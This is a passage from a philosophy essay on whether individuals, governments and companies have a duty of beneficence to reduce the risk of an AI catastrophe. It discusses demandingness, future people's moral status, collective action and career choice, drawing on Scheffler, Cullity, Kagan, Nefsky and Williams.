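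Floris thinks future people have rights now, but weaker ones than ours. Being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters, just as an opportunity to educate children has value only because of the education it could provide. Floris concludes that future people will have the same moral status as us once they are alive, but have a lower status until then. On this view, if we had to choose between protecting future people from climate change and feeding people who are starving today, and the interests at stake were equally weighty, we should feed the starving. But the serious interests of future people can still outweigh our trivial ones.

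For Floris, the difference depends on moral status, not on distance in time. Lloyd defends something close to the view that the future matters less because it is further away, arguing that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save. But the results of Floris's view can be equally strange. One bomb might be set to kill a five-year-old today and another to kill a five-year-old in ten years. The second child has not been conceived, but it is hard to believe that planting the second bomb would violate a weaker right.

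Floris's view also applies less well to extinction than to climate change. The rights Floris describes include those to a sustainable environment and enough material resources. People can have a claim to these things if they are going to exist, but it does not follow that they have a claim to be brought into existence. Unruh, in *On our special relationship with future generations*, also argues that we have special responsibilities to future people because we bring them into existence. That, too, seems a better reason to leave them a decent world than to make sure that they are born.

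### Counting only people now alive

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the 8 billion people who already exist. Mogensen's argument about Hiroko does not apply to them, because the catastrophe would make each of them worse off. Floris's argument does not apply either, because they are already persons with full moral status. By 2050, some of them will have died of other causes and other people will have been born. Those born by then would also have lives to lose, so preventing their deaths would not just be a matter of creating happy people.

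Leaving out future generations therefore removes some of the most disputed premises from the case for a duty, but it also makes the expected benefit much smaller. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, that 1 billion dollars of carefully targeted spending has one chance in 100,000 of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If each dollar has the same effect, 5,000 dollars has one chance in 20 billion, which is a twentieth of the chance assumed in the donor's example. The table compares the two, assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone. It uses 100 trillion as the number of future people, a figure Greaves and MacAskill include in a deliberately pessimistic calculation.

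| Expected lives from a 5,000-dollar gift | One chance in a billion | One chance in 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the 8 billion people now alive | 8 | 0.4 |
| Adding 100 trillion future people | about 100,000 | about 5,000 |

The same money given to the health charity saves about one life. If future people count in full, AI safety work does far better than that, even on the lower bound. If only living people count, it does better on the example's assumption and worse on the lower bound, and nobody knows which figure is more accurate. Someone who leaves out future generations therefore cannot assume that AI safety work is a near-best option.

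The stakes-sensitivity principle could apply to the stakes of the catastrophe or to those of the donor's choice. The catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, but the donor's gift would save only about eight lives in expectation. Someone with 40,000 dollars could almost certainly save about eight people by giving to the health charity. If eight lives are enough to trigger the principle, that person also has a duty to give whenever the cost to them is comparatively minor, and the principle becomes nearly as demanding as Singer's. If eight lives are not enough, the donor cannot establish a duty under the principle by appealing to the 8 billion, because the gift will almost certainly not save them.

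The principle applies much more clearly to people whose decisions have large effects. Suppose a minister could sign a regulation that would lower the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1%, with no serious harm to anyone and little sacrifice from the minister. Signing would save, in expectation, 8 million people who are now alive. The latitude Unruh allows could not excuse a minister who refused to sign because he cared more about music.

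The cost may still excuse a private donor, if 5,000 dollars is more than a minor sacrifice. But a donor who will give the money away in any case cannot defend choosing the health charity on that ground, because both gifts cost the same. That donor would have to argue that donors may choose whom to help, or that the patient has a stronger claim.

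## How much sacrifice beneficence can require

A donor who keeps the 5,000 dollars can say that giving it away would be too great a sacrifice. Whether that is a good excuse depends on how much more weight donors may give to their own losses than to other people's, and on whether earlier gifts count toward the sacrifice. Most philosophers who have tried to set a limit were thinking about famine or poverty, where each gift is almost certain to help a few people.

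### Counting your own losses many times over

Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, a book that first came out in 1982, proposes a prerogative to count your own interests for more than other people's, in a fixed proportion. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, writes a simple version as a formula. Morality requires an act of you only if the act maximises

your own welfare + (everyone else's total welfare) / k

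where k is a number greater than 1. The formula is a simplification, since Scheffler's prerogative covers a person's projects and commitments as well as their welfare. It only removes requirements, so you remain free to do what is best for everyone.

For example, suppose losing 5,000 dollars would be one thousandth as bad for the donor as dying. Multiplying this thousandth by k gives the number of lives a gift must save before morality can require it. In the last column of the table, the gift lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in ten million, a hundred times as much as in the original example, and so saves 800 lives in expectation.

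| Factor k | The donor's loss counts as | Health charity: 1 life | AI safety work: 8 expected lives | AI safety work: 800 expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 lives | must give | must give | must give |
| 2,000 | 2 lives | may refuse | must give | must give |
| 20,000 | 20 lives | may refuse | may refuse | must give |

Multiplying the donor's own loss by a factor of 100 does not let the donor keep the money, even when only one patient's life is at stake. That takes a factor above 1,000, which gives people far too much protection against larger losses. If losing both legs is half as bad as dying, a factor of 2,000 allows you to keep your legs rather than save 999 strangers.

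One solution is to give up the fixed factor. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposes a prerogative on which losses, values and reasons do not rise in proportion. We might, for instance, multiply a crippling loss by a hundred and a modest one by only ten. You could then keep your legs rather than save one stranger, but the donor would have to give the $5,000 to the health charity.

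### When future people count in full

Mogensen argues that no reasonable extra weight on your own interests can outweigh the far future. If the Earth supports at least a billion people at a time for another billion years, at least 10^16 people could live after us. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth as much as saving 100 million lives. You could refuse to die for that reduction only if you were allowed to count your own life more than 100 million times as heavily as a stranger's.

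A factor of 100 million may only sound large, so Mogensen judges it by what it permits, using risks of death. If the factor is k, you cannot be morally required to accept a risk of death greater than n/k to save n people for certain. A factor of 100 million would therefore let you refuse a 2% risk of death even if taking it would certainly save a million people.

If there is even a 1% chance that humanity will spread to the stars and that computers will run future minds, people would have to be allowed to weight their own lives more than 10^20 times as heavily as other people's. Otherwise, they would be required to die for the tiniest reductions in risk. But with a weight that large, you could refuse to take a one-in-ten-billion risk of dying even to save everyone alive today. Mogensen points out that an ordinary drive to the supermarket is more dangerous than that.

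These results assume that people who might never exist count as much as people with lives to lose. Mogensen's own argument about Hiroko is a reason to doubt that the chance to create happy people can require anything of us. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point saves 80 lives in expectation, and a factor of 100 is enough to let you refuse to die for it. With the same factor, you could still have to take a 1% risk of death to save one person for certain, which is strict but not absurd. So Scheffler's approach gives fairly reasonable answers about dying for people alive today, though its answers about sacrificing 5,000 dollars are less reasonable.

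Some large demands remain even if we leave out happy future lives. Mogensen gives the example of infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills one in 320,000 American newborns after a short life of severe suffering. At that rate, 10^16 future people would include more than 30 billion such children. Anyone who thinks we have strong reasons to prevent miserable lives could face demands as extreme as before, though the money might have to go to something other than preventing extinction.

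### Blaming the state of the world

Defenders of utilitarianism often say that it is demanding only because the world is in such a bad state. Elizabeth Ashford describes widespread extreme poverty as "a constant emergency situation", and people accept that emergencies can require large sacrifices. If wealth were more equal and governments were better, utilitarianism might require very little of anyone. On this view, how demanding a moral theory is depends on facts that could have been otherwise, so it is unfair to hold those facts against the theory.

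Mogensen answers with an economic model that Frank Ramsey introduced in 1928. Everyone in a given generation is equally rich, and each generation decides how much to consume and how much to invest for later ones. In a simple version, the share of output that a generation must save to maximise total welfare over time is approximately

(r − δ) / (η × r)

where r is the return on investment, δ is the chance of extinction in each period, and η measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. With a return of 4%, an extinction risk of 0.1% and η equal to 1, the answer is 97.5%. There is no poverty in this world and no emergency, yet people must give up nearly everything they produce.

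Setting η at 2 halves the figure to about 49%. But then someone who spends 36,000 dollars a year must give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1% loss, or 3.60 dollars, to a person living on 360 dollars. Southan observes that this only moves the excessive demand back to our own time.

The model is very crude, as Mogensen grants, but it shows that a theory can be extremely demanding in a fairly happy world. The danger from AI is closer to Ashford's emergency. AI companies are creating the danger now, and a treaty might bring it under control, so one could argue that people owe unusually large sacrifices only until one does. That is easier to accept if the treaty takes five years than if it takes fifty, because an emergency that lasts for a donor's whole adult life leaves no normal period for pursuing other plans.

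### What people go without when others may refuse

David Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007) questions whether it makes sense to reject a moral theory for being too demanding. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Many people think Joe may refuse because giving up a kidney is too much to ask. But under a morality that lets Joe refuse, Sally can be left to die, which is far worse for her than living with one kidney would be for him.

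Sally's loss is a passive demand, a loss that people bear because a moral theory permits others not to help them. Sobel concludes that the demandingness objection assumes that what Joe would lose by helping matters more than what Sally loses if she isn't helped, which a consequentialist has no reason to accept.

Non-consequentialists can reply that they have an independent reason to treat the two costs differently, since the kidney is part of Joe's body. In *Help!*, Frowe (2026) develops a view of this kind without appealing to prerogatives. Frowe argues that duties to rescue are limited because we are required to use ourselves as a means to other people's benefit only up to a point, and that this also explains why others may not force us beyond that point. The argument is persuasive about kidneys and about bodies more generally. But someone who gives up $5,000 is less clearly using themselves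 as a means, so a defence of keeping the money may need a separate argument about property.

Mogensen adds that Sobel's criticism works much less well once the far future dominates the calculation. A utilitarian who puts future generations first will direct money away from the poorest people alive, which imposes a heavy passive demand on them. Because of the non-identity problem, letting the future go worse often imposes no such demand on the people who will live in it. Preventing extinction could even increase the number of people whose lives are not worth living, since a small share of a vast population will have such lives. Mogensen thinks utilitarianism is less plausible overall without Sobel's reply.

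However, an AI catastrophe would kill people who already exist. If the donor keeps the money, each of them bears a small passive demand, though a far lighter one than the patient whom the health charity could have treated. Passive demands therefore give the donor a strong reason not to spend the money on a holiday, but they support AI safety work over the health charity only if we add up the tiny risks to 8 billion people.

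### One request after another

A limit on each sacrifice may not protect anyone from a long series of them. The health charity might repeatedly ask a donor with 200,000 dollars in savings for 5,000 dollars, enough to save another life each time. If the donor may refuse only when the next gift would take more than a tenth of what they have left, they must give 31 times, which leaves them with 45,000 dollars. They must give again whenever their salary brings their savings back up to 50,000 dollars. If they may instead stop after giving away a tenth of their original savings, they need to give only four times.

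Garrett Cullity compares two ways of counting a donor's sacrifices in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004). On an iterative approach, only the next sacrifice matters, as though each person in need were the first. On an aggregative approach, what the donor has already given up matters too.

The iterative approach leads to what Cullity calls the Extreme Demand. This requires you to keep contributing until there are no more lives to save, or until your share of the cost of saving one more life is alone a large enough sacrifice to excuse you. The argument for it is that a beneficent person helps a drowning man because he needs help, and he needs it just as much if the rescuer has already saved a thousand other people. Brand-Ballard's review of *The Moral Demands of Affluence* explains that, for Cullity, adding up past help seems to lump these people together and ignore each person's need.

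Against this, Cullity imagines a "nightmare scenario" in which you meet dying people everywhere you go and could save any of them with little sacrifice. Koltonski reports in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live* that Cullity finds it more attractive to say that you could spend your mornings saving lives and your afternoons living your own life. That is still a great deal to ask, but it leaves time for friends and your own work.

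Cullity also tries to show that the Extreme Demand undermines itself. Koltonski illustrates the argument with a musician who needs the subway fare to reach an audition. If beneficence requires you to pay the fare, it cannot be wrong for the musician to have a career in music. But under the Extreme Demand it is wrong, because the musician could be doing more to save lives. We would then have no duty to help people with their careers or friendships, or even to reunite a long-parted family. Cullity finds this absurd and concludes that we should reject the Extreme Demand.

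Brand-Ballard is not convinced, and imagines that you have dropped a bag of diamonds in a river, some of them yours but most of them stolen. Your interest in your own diamonds gives other people some reason to help you, even if the theft gives them a stronger reason not to. A drowning man's friendships can likewise give us a reason to save him, even if he should have spent less time with his friends and more on charity. Leaving him to drown will not make anyone more charitable. This seems right, so the case against the Extreme Demand rests mostly on how unreasonable it seems to leave people no life of their own.

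Koltonski argues that people are entitled to enough space to live their own lives, but that this doesn't refute Singer, because they may still have an extreme duty. On this view, when unjust institutions cause so much desperate need that the duty takes over comfortable people's lives, the institutions wrong those people as well as the people in need. Someone who had to spend decades reducing a danger that AI companies created might have a similar complaint against those companies. But the complaint wouldn't make the danger any smaller, so on this view it wouldn't excuse them from helping.

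### A limit over a lifetime

Cullity's own answer is aggregative. In Brand-Ballard's rough summary, we may pursue any good that is important enough for beneficence to require other people to help us keep it. This permits friendships and serious personal projects, but probably not buying the new clothes in Singer's essay. *Requirement*, the chapter of Cullity's book on the practical implications, calls this view "not puritanical", though it still rules out some ordinary spending.

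Pummer devotes a chapter of *The Rules of Rescue* to frequent rescues. The distinction between requiring and permitting reasons explains how past gifts can excuse the donor without making the fifth patient's need less important. The donor who has already given four times has as strong a requiring reason to save the fifth patient as they had to save the first. But they may now have a stronger permitting reason to keep their money, because the next 5,000 dollars would come on top of the 20,000 they have already given.

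But a lifetime limit needs an exception for rescues like the one at the pond. A donor who passes a drowning child on the way home from making the fourth gift must still rescue the child. Most people face such emergencies so rarely that this exception hardly affects their total sacrifice. In the nightmare scenario, though, rescues would take up the whole day, and some limit would have to apply to them as well.

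The limit applies to how much people sacrifice, not how many lives they save. A donor who gives 20,000 dollars to AI safety work will almost certainly save nobody, but has given up just as much as one who saves four patients with the same amount. If only successful rescues counted, someone who supported unlikely projects could give away everything they owned without fulfilling any of their duty.

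### Sacrifices that will probably achieve nothing

Knowing that an effort will probably fail does not always excuse someone from making it. Suppose a hiker is lost in one of twenty snowy valleys, and twenty villagers can each search a different valley overnight. Nineteen of them will spend a cold night searching the wrong valley, and they all know this when they set out. None of them would be justified in staying home merely because the hiker is probably in someone else's valley.

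The low chance of finding the hiker reduces how much each villager must give up, as with the rope in the wind. But with a 5% chance of success, searching one valley also saves only a twentieth of a life in expectation. The example therefore doesn't show whether a low chance excuses people when the expected number of lives saved stays the same.

Losing your job to save eight people for certain saves as many lives in expectation as losing it for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion, so Scheffler's formula, applied to expected lives, treats the two cases alike and can require the same sacrifice in both. But refusing lets eight people die in the first case and almost certainly lets nobody die in the second. Anyone who doubts that we may add up everyone's small chance of being saved by the same improbable event can therefore hold that beneficence requires less of us in the second case.

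The disagreement matters little if the sacrifice is 50 dollars, which a well-off person should probably be willing to give on either view. It matters much more if the sacrifice is a job, a healthy body or a life. Even apart from the number of future people involved, Mogensen's examples seem extreme partly because they require a person to die for a change in the odds that will almost certainly make no difference.

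Giving repeatedly does not help the donor much either. Thirty-one gifts to the health charity save about 31 people, but the same $155,000 spent on AI safety work has only a 31 in a billion chance of saving anyone.

### A duty without an agreed amount

These views agree that beneficence requires some sacrifice, but not unlimited sacrifice. Even under the Extreme Demand, a donor may stop when the next contribution would be too great a sacrifice. Neither Cullity's limits nor a prerogative with a reasonable factor allows a well-off person to go through life without giving up anything for strangers, and Kant's argument against a policy of never helping supports the same conclusion.

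Between those extremes, nobody has found a way to calculate the right amount. The donor with 200,000 dollars had to give away 20,000 under one rule and at least 155,000 under the other, but both rules used a tenth only because it is a convenient fraction. The 10% of income that Mogensen pledged is also a round number. A donor who asks whether another 5,000 dollars is too much will have to weigh how much the money matters to their life and how much they have already given.

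## Many possible rescuers and small individual shares

Millions of people could afford to give 5,000 dollars to AI safety work, and most of them give nothing. A donor might conclude that this leaves more for her to do, or that it would be unfair to expect her to do it. She might also wonder whether one gift among so many changes anything.

### The duty of a crowd

Suppose several strong swimmers are on a beach when someone starts to drown. Miller argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that the duty to save them falls first on the group. The members must then coordinate, perhaps by drawing straws, and a fair division gives each person a duty of their own. If the others pick Darren because they are prejudiced against people like him, the division is unfair and he has no duty of justice to go.

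Miller considers a case in which Alice tries to get the other bystanders to agree on a plan to save a bather. She offers to swim out herself if they choose her, but they ignore her. Miller thinks she has a strong moral reason to save the bather but no duty of justice to do so, because nothing singles her out from the rest. He compares her to Charles, who borrowed Mary's car with Ben. The car was damaged in an accident while they had it, so each of them owes Mary half the cost of the repair. If Ben refuses to pay, Charles does not owe Ben's half too.

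In the same way, if five people could each save one of five victims and four of them walk away, justice requires the fifth to save only one. That person may still have what Miller calls a humanitarian duty to save the others, provided the burden is not excessive. Ignoring this duty would be wrong, but other people generally may not enforce it, and the victims have a complaint only against the four who left. Miller's distinction therefore matters more to bystanders considering force than to the fifth rescuer, who may act wrongly by stopping after one rescue whichever kind of duty applies.

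Miller reports an objection from Stephanie Collins, who thinks that a crowd with no way of making decisions cannot have a duty. On her view, its members have only a duty to form a group that can act. Her objection is more persuasive about the millions of people who could help with AI risk than about five people on a beach. But Collins and Miller agree that the members should first get organised.

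### Doing more than your share

Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) sets a firmer limit, known as the compliance condition: beneficence cannot require more sacrifice from you than it would if everyone did their part. Suppose a clinic costs 100,000 dollars and 1,000 people could split the cost equally. If all of them contributed, each would give 100 dollars. If 900 refuse, the other 100 people would have to give 1,000 dollars each to build it, but Murphy's condition still requires them to give only 100 dollars each.

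That seems fair to the donors, but much less fair to the patients. Murphy's condition would let the fifth rescuer on the beach stop after one rescue if each further rescue meant a further sacrifice. Miller mentions Michael Ridge's view that we should divide the burden left by people who refuse to help fairly between the remaining rescuers and the victims. Murphy's condition puts all of it on the victims. Miller at least leaves the rescuer with a humanitarian duty, which fits better with how most people would judge someone who sat down and watched four people drown.

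To apply the condition to AI, we must also take "everyone did their part" to mean that everyone who could help did so, given the danger that actually exists. If it meant that every AI company took proper care, there might be little danger left and nothing for a donor to pay for. By the same reasoning, nobody would ever have to help the victim of a crime, since there would be no victims if everyone obeyed the law.

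### Chickens, crates and paper T-shirts

Fair shares would hardly matter if one person's share achieved nothing. The best-known reply, in Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), uses the example of buying chicken from a factory farm. A butcher might wait until he has sold 25 chickens and then order another crate of 25. Your purchase therefore probably has no effect, but it has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected effect is one more chicken suffering, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken as he sold it. This holds for any crate size, because a one in T chance of affecting T chickens always equals one chicken in expectation.

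Kagan then corrects a detail. If 67 people buy chickens today, the butcher will order two crates, just as he would for 66, so none of the buyers makes a difference. Even the fiftieth doesn't, because without that buyer somebody else would be the fiftieth. A purchase matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, in which case any one of the buyers could have prevented the last order by not buying. Without special information, the chance of this is still one in 25. But Kagan accepts that if you know for certain that 66 other people will buy chickens today, your purchase will not affect the order.

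Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that we usually do have special information. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Your purchase would add one shirt to production in expectation only if it had a one in 5,000 chance of being the sale that takes him past 18,000. The real chance is far smaller, because his sales never come close to that number. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as the unsold meat that supermarkets pass on to dog food plants. So even if n people together have some effect, we cannot infer that each should expect to cause one nth of it.

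*The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection* quotes a related objection to the butcher story from the philosopher Julia Nefsky. Shops also consider their marketing plans and competitors when they order, and a farm probably produces as much as it can. If one butcher orders less, the distributor may simply look for another customer.

Chappell answers in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that the strongest arguments of this kind count as much against the whole group acting as against one person acting. For example, if a thousand of Richard's customers stopped buying his shirts, he would still print 20,000, so they have no more reason to organise a boycott than any one of them has to stop buying.

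### One in a million on average

Suppose that 10,000 people together reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The average share is a reduction of one in a million, a thousand times the effect assumed for the donor's 5,000 dollars. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the average person's share is 8,000 lives saved in expectation.

But an equal share of what a group achieves may differ greatly from what one member adds. Kagan rejects dividing the credit equally, using an example from Derek Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them could have saved them all. If we credited each person with five lives, the fifth would be justified in joining the other four instead of saving somebody else who will otherwise die. A donor who gives to an AI safety project that already has enough money, and leaves the health charity's patient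 untreated, could be making the same mistake.

The average can mislead. Suppose the 10,000 people are experts whom a campaign has asked to sign a petition. If at least 6,000 sign, the government will adopt a rule that cuts the risk by one percentage point. How much your signature adds depends on how many of the other 9,999 you expect to sign.

| Other signatures you expect | Chance that yours is decisive | How much you reduce the risk |
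|---|---|---|
| Any number, all equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | one in a million |
| About 6,000, almost always within 100 | about 1 in 125 | about 80 in a million |
| About 7,500, almost always within 100 | practically nil | practically nil |
| About 3,000, almost always within 100 | practically nil | practically nil |

Kagan's argument fits the first row and Budolfson's fits the last two. Chappell's reply works well when you expect 7,500 signatures, because the campaign would already have enough, but less well when you expect 3,000. One more signature would then be useless, but 3,000 more would win, so you might do more good by recruiting other people than by signing. If they could realistically be recruited, you can no longer be sure the total will stay near 3,000, so your own signature is more likely to matter. Real governments rarely count signatures up to a fixed number, and that uncertainty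 makes it harder to say that one person's share is nil.

The dispute is harder to settle when each contribution seems too small to affect anyone. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) discusses Parfit's example of 10,000 people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop, which he will not notice. Kagan thinks there must be a point at which an extra pint makes a noticeable difference, and Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that the leading theories of vagueness support that conclusion. The donor can avoid this puzzle because an AI catastrophe either happens or does not, so they have a tiny chance of making an enormous difference.

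Nefsky's own answer is that an act can help without making a difference, as long as it is not superfluous. Suppose two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill and a third has only a quarter. The two bills together will buy three bars. The quarter cannot help buy another, whichever bills the others put in, so adding it would be superfluous. Nefsky thinks a pint is not superfluous in this way while the outcome in the desert is still open. If a machine were certain to fill the water cart anyway, your reason to give up your water would be weaker or would disappear.

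Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this account fails by Nefsky's own standards. Even if the account succeeds, knowing that a gift to AI safety work would help isn't enough to compare it with treating a patient. The donor also needs some idea of how much the gift would help.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises a further problem that applies even if the expected effects are large. In one example, Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's drives produces the same emissions and pleasure as one of Green's, a calculation of expected harm must treat the two drives alike. Either Lavish's drive is permissible or Green's is wrong, and Nefsky finds both results implausible.

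A gift to AI safety work has the same expected benefit whether the donor has never given before or has given for years. But non-consequentialists can treat the two donors differently, since past gifts may strengthen the reason that permits a donor to keep the money.

### What a government should pay

A government can avoid many of these problems by taxing everyone. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the risk that one of these disasters kills at least 5 billion people at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. They apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, disease monitoring,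 arms control and AI safety research.

| Input or result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | under 400 billion dollars |
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe | at least 0.1 percentage points |
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | at least 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, from 330 million | at least 181,500 |
| Value at 7 million dollars a life | 1.27 trillion dollars |
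| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | 646 billion dollars |

The $7 million figure is the lowest in the range the US Department of Transportation uses, and is based on how much people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. With a higher value per life and a lower discount rate too, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

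The weakest input is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by asking us to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one. They say the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the programme would fail the test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points. The case for the AI part depends less on this estimate, since they expect AI safety and governance to cost no more than about 10 billion dollars, which would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by just one in 65,000.

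This argument also avoids the dispute over adding up tiny claims. The average American would pay about $1,200 over the decade for extra safety worth nearly $2,000 to them, whereas the benefit of a private donation is spread among 8 billion people. Shulman and Thornley think voters would accept such a programme because it protects them, but would reject one that imposed heavy burdens on them for the sake of people who might never exist.

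The same figures give a rough idea of what Murphy's condition could require. If 10 billion dollars is the right amount to spend on AI and Americans divided it equally, each would owe about 30 dollars. If they divided it fairly, the rich would owe more. Since the condition limits a person's total sacrifice for all good causes, someone who has paid their 30 dollars might still owe money to the health charity.

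### Votes, letters and signatures

In another of Miller's cases, you see a swimmer in trouble and alert the lifeguard, who says he will help after he finishes his beer and sandwich. If he will not act in time, you have a humanitarian duty to go in yourself. But Miller thinks that a non-swimmer on the beach who can use force should first try to make the lifeguard do his job. If governments are responsible for protecting people from AI, citizens should likewise start by pressing them to act. Voting or writing to a representative usually takes an hour or less, which for most people is a much smaller sacrifice than 5,000 dollars.

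One vote or letter may seem as useless as one T-shirt. Nefsky doubts that a government's decision will depend on whether any one ordinary person signs a petition or attends a protest. Nye is more optimistic in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, and finds it plausible that a small chance of a large effect gives us a reason to vote for good environmental policies. Suppose your vote has one chance in 10 million of deciding an election, and only one candidate would fund Shulman and Thornley's programme. If the programme would prevent an expected 5 million deaths, your vote saves half a life in expectation, which is a lot for an hour's effort. But if polls show one candidate far ahead, Budolfson's objection applies and your vote is worth almost nothing.

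Even so, a very small requiring reason is enough to make an act a duty when the act takes almost no effort. Political action is therefore probably the first thing most citizens owe. They probably owe more, because signing a petition involves almost no sacrifice, and a well-off person's duty of beneficence requires some real sacrifice over a lifetime.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies tried an undemanding collective act of this kind by publishing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories explain that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's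 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did.

By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison 2026). Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first day, when 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed. Signing was probably safe for most of them, since Anthropic's chief executive signed and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Still, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous in the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, so some employees may have feared consequences at work.

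Dividing the credit equally would again be misleading. The first well-known scientists to sign probably encouraged others, while one more engineer's name after the first thousand added very little. The wording may also have limited what the signatories could achieve together. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement plays down the danger. Mowshowitz largely agrees about the danger but thinks stronger wording would have attracted fewer people. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

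The companies have a weaker excuse than Alice. She did not put the bather in danger, so she can fairly ask why she should do everyone else's share of the rescue. A company that builds a dangerous system is itself adding to the danger, and it has a duty not to do so even if its rivals are less careful.

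## Whether one can be required to change career

Most people could do far more about AI risk with their careers than with a signature or a gift of 5,000 dollars. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, points out that a career typically takes up more than 80,000 hours. Suppose a 25-year-old civil engineer could spend the next 40 years on AI safety, and her work would reduce by one in 10 million the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. She would save 800 lives in expectation. If she stays in engineering, she will give the health charity 10,000 dollars a year, or 400,000 dollars in total, which will save 80 people at 5,000 dollars each. Does she have a duty to change career?

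She could lose a great deal by changing career. She might have to retrain for several years on little or no pay, and then move to a city far from her partner's job and her parents. She would have to give up designing bridges, which she has wanted to do since she was a child. She might also find that nobody will hire her, or that she is a poor researcher, and by then her engineering skills will be out of date.

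The effect on her income is harder to predict. A small charity might pay her less than she earns now. But in an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. That would come to $300,000 over a 2,000-hour working year, although the rate was for at most a day's work and a newcomer could not expect it. Some people would therefore earn more by moving into AI safety, and they cannot use lost income as an excuse for staying where they are.

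### George and the laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued against using a calculation to decide what someone does with their life. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he imagines George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, who cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly, but Williams thinks this is the wrong answer.

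Williams explains that people have commitments, such as to a cause, a person or a career, and that some of these are what their lives are about. Expecting George to drop his commitment whenever other people's plans change which option has the best consequences is, he says, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". Adding George's distress to the calculation would not answer his objection, because he thinks the work is wrong and does not regard that objection as an unpleasant feeling to be weighed.

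Unlike George, the engineer would be leaving work she loves for work she approves of. George is more like a researcher who believes nobody should be building advanced AI and is offered a safety job at an AI company that would otherwise go to someone less careful. Williams's argument gives that researcher a strong reason to refuse. It gives the engineer a reason too, but only if bridges are close to what her life is about, and at 25 they may not be. MacAskill observes that many people choosing a career have not yet formed any deep moral commitments, so they would not betray one by taking a job that does more good.

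MacAskill also gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm, and hated it, to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks integrity always means refusing to take part in what you object to. But it does not show that Engels would have acted wrongly if he had refused, and MacAskill is asking which careers do the most good, not which are obligatory.

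Williams did not think that integrity always takes priority. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, will shoot one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. The example might support requiring the engineer to give up bridges, which is much less terrible than killing someone and would save 800 lives in expectation. But Jim is almost certain to save the nineteen, whereas the engineer has one chance in 10 million of saving anybody. Williams also thought it might matter that the captives are real people in front of Jim, rather than "hypothetical, or future, or merely elsewhere".

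### Free choice of work

Suppose the engineer would be better off in AI safety, even after retraining and moving. In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, Pummer (2025) calls helping others "compensated altruism" when it is also better for the helper. In one example, you can spend your life working in medicine or in music. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine would let you save many lives and pays so much more that you would be better off overall. Pummer thinks it is still permissible to choose music.

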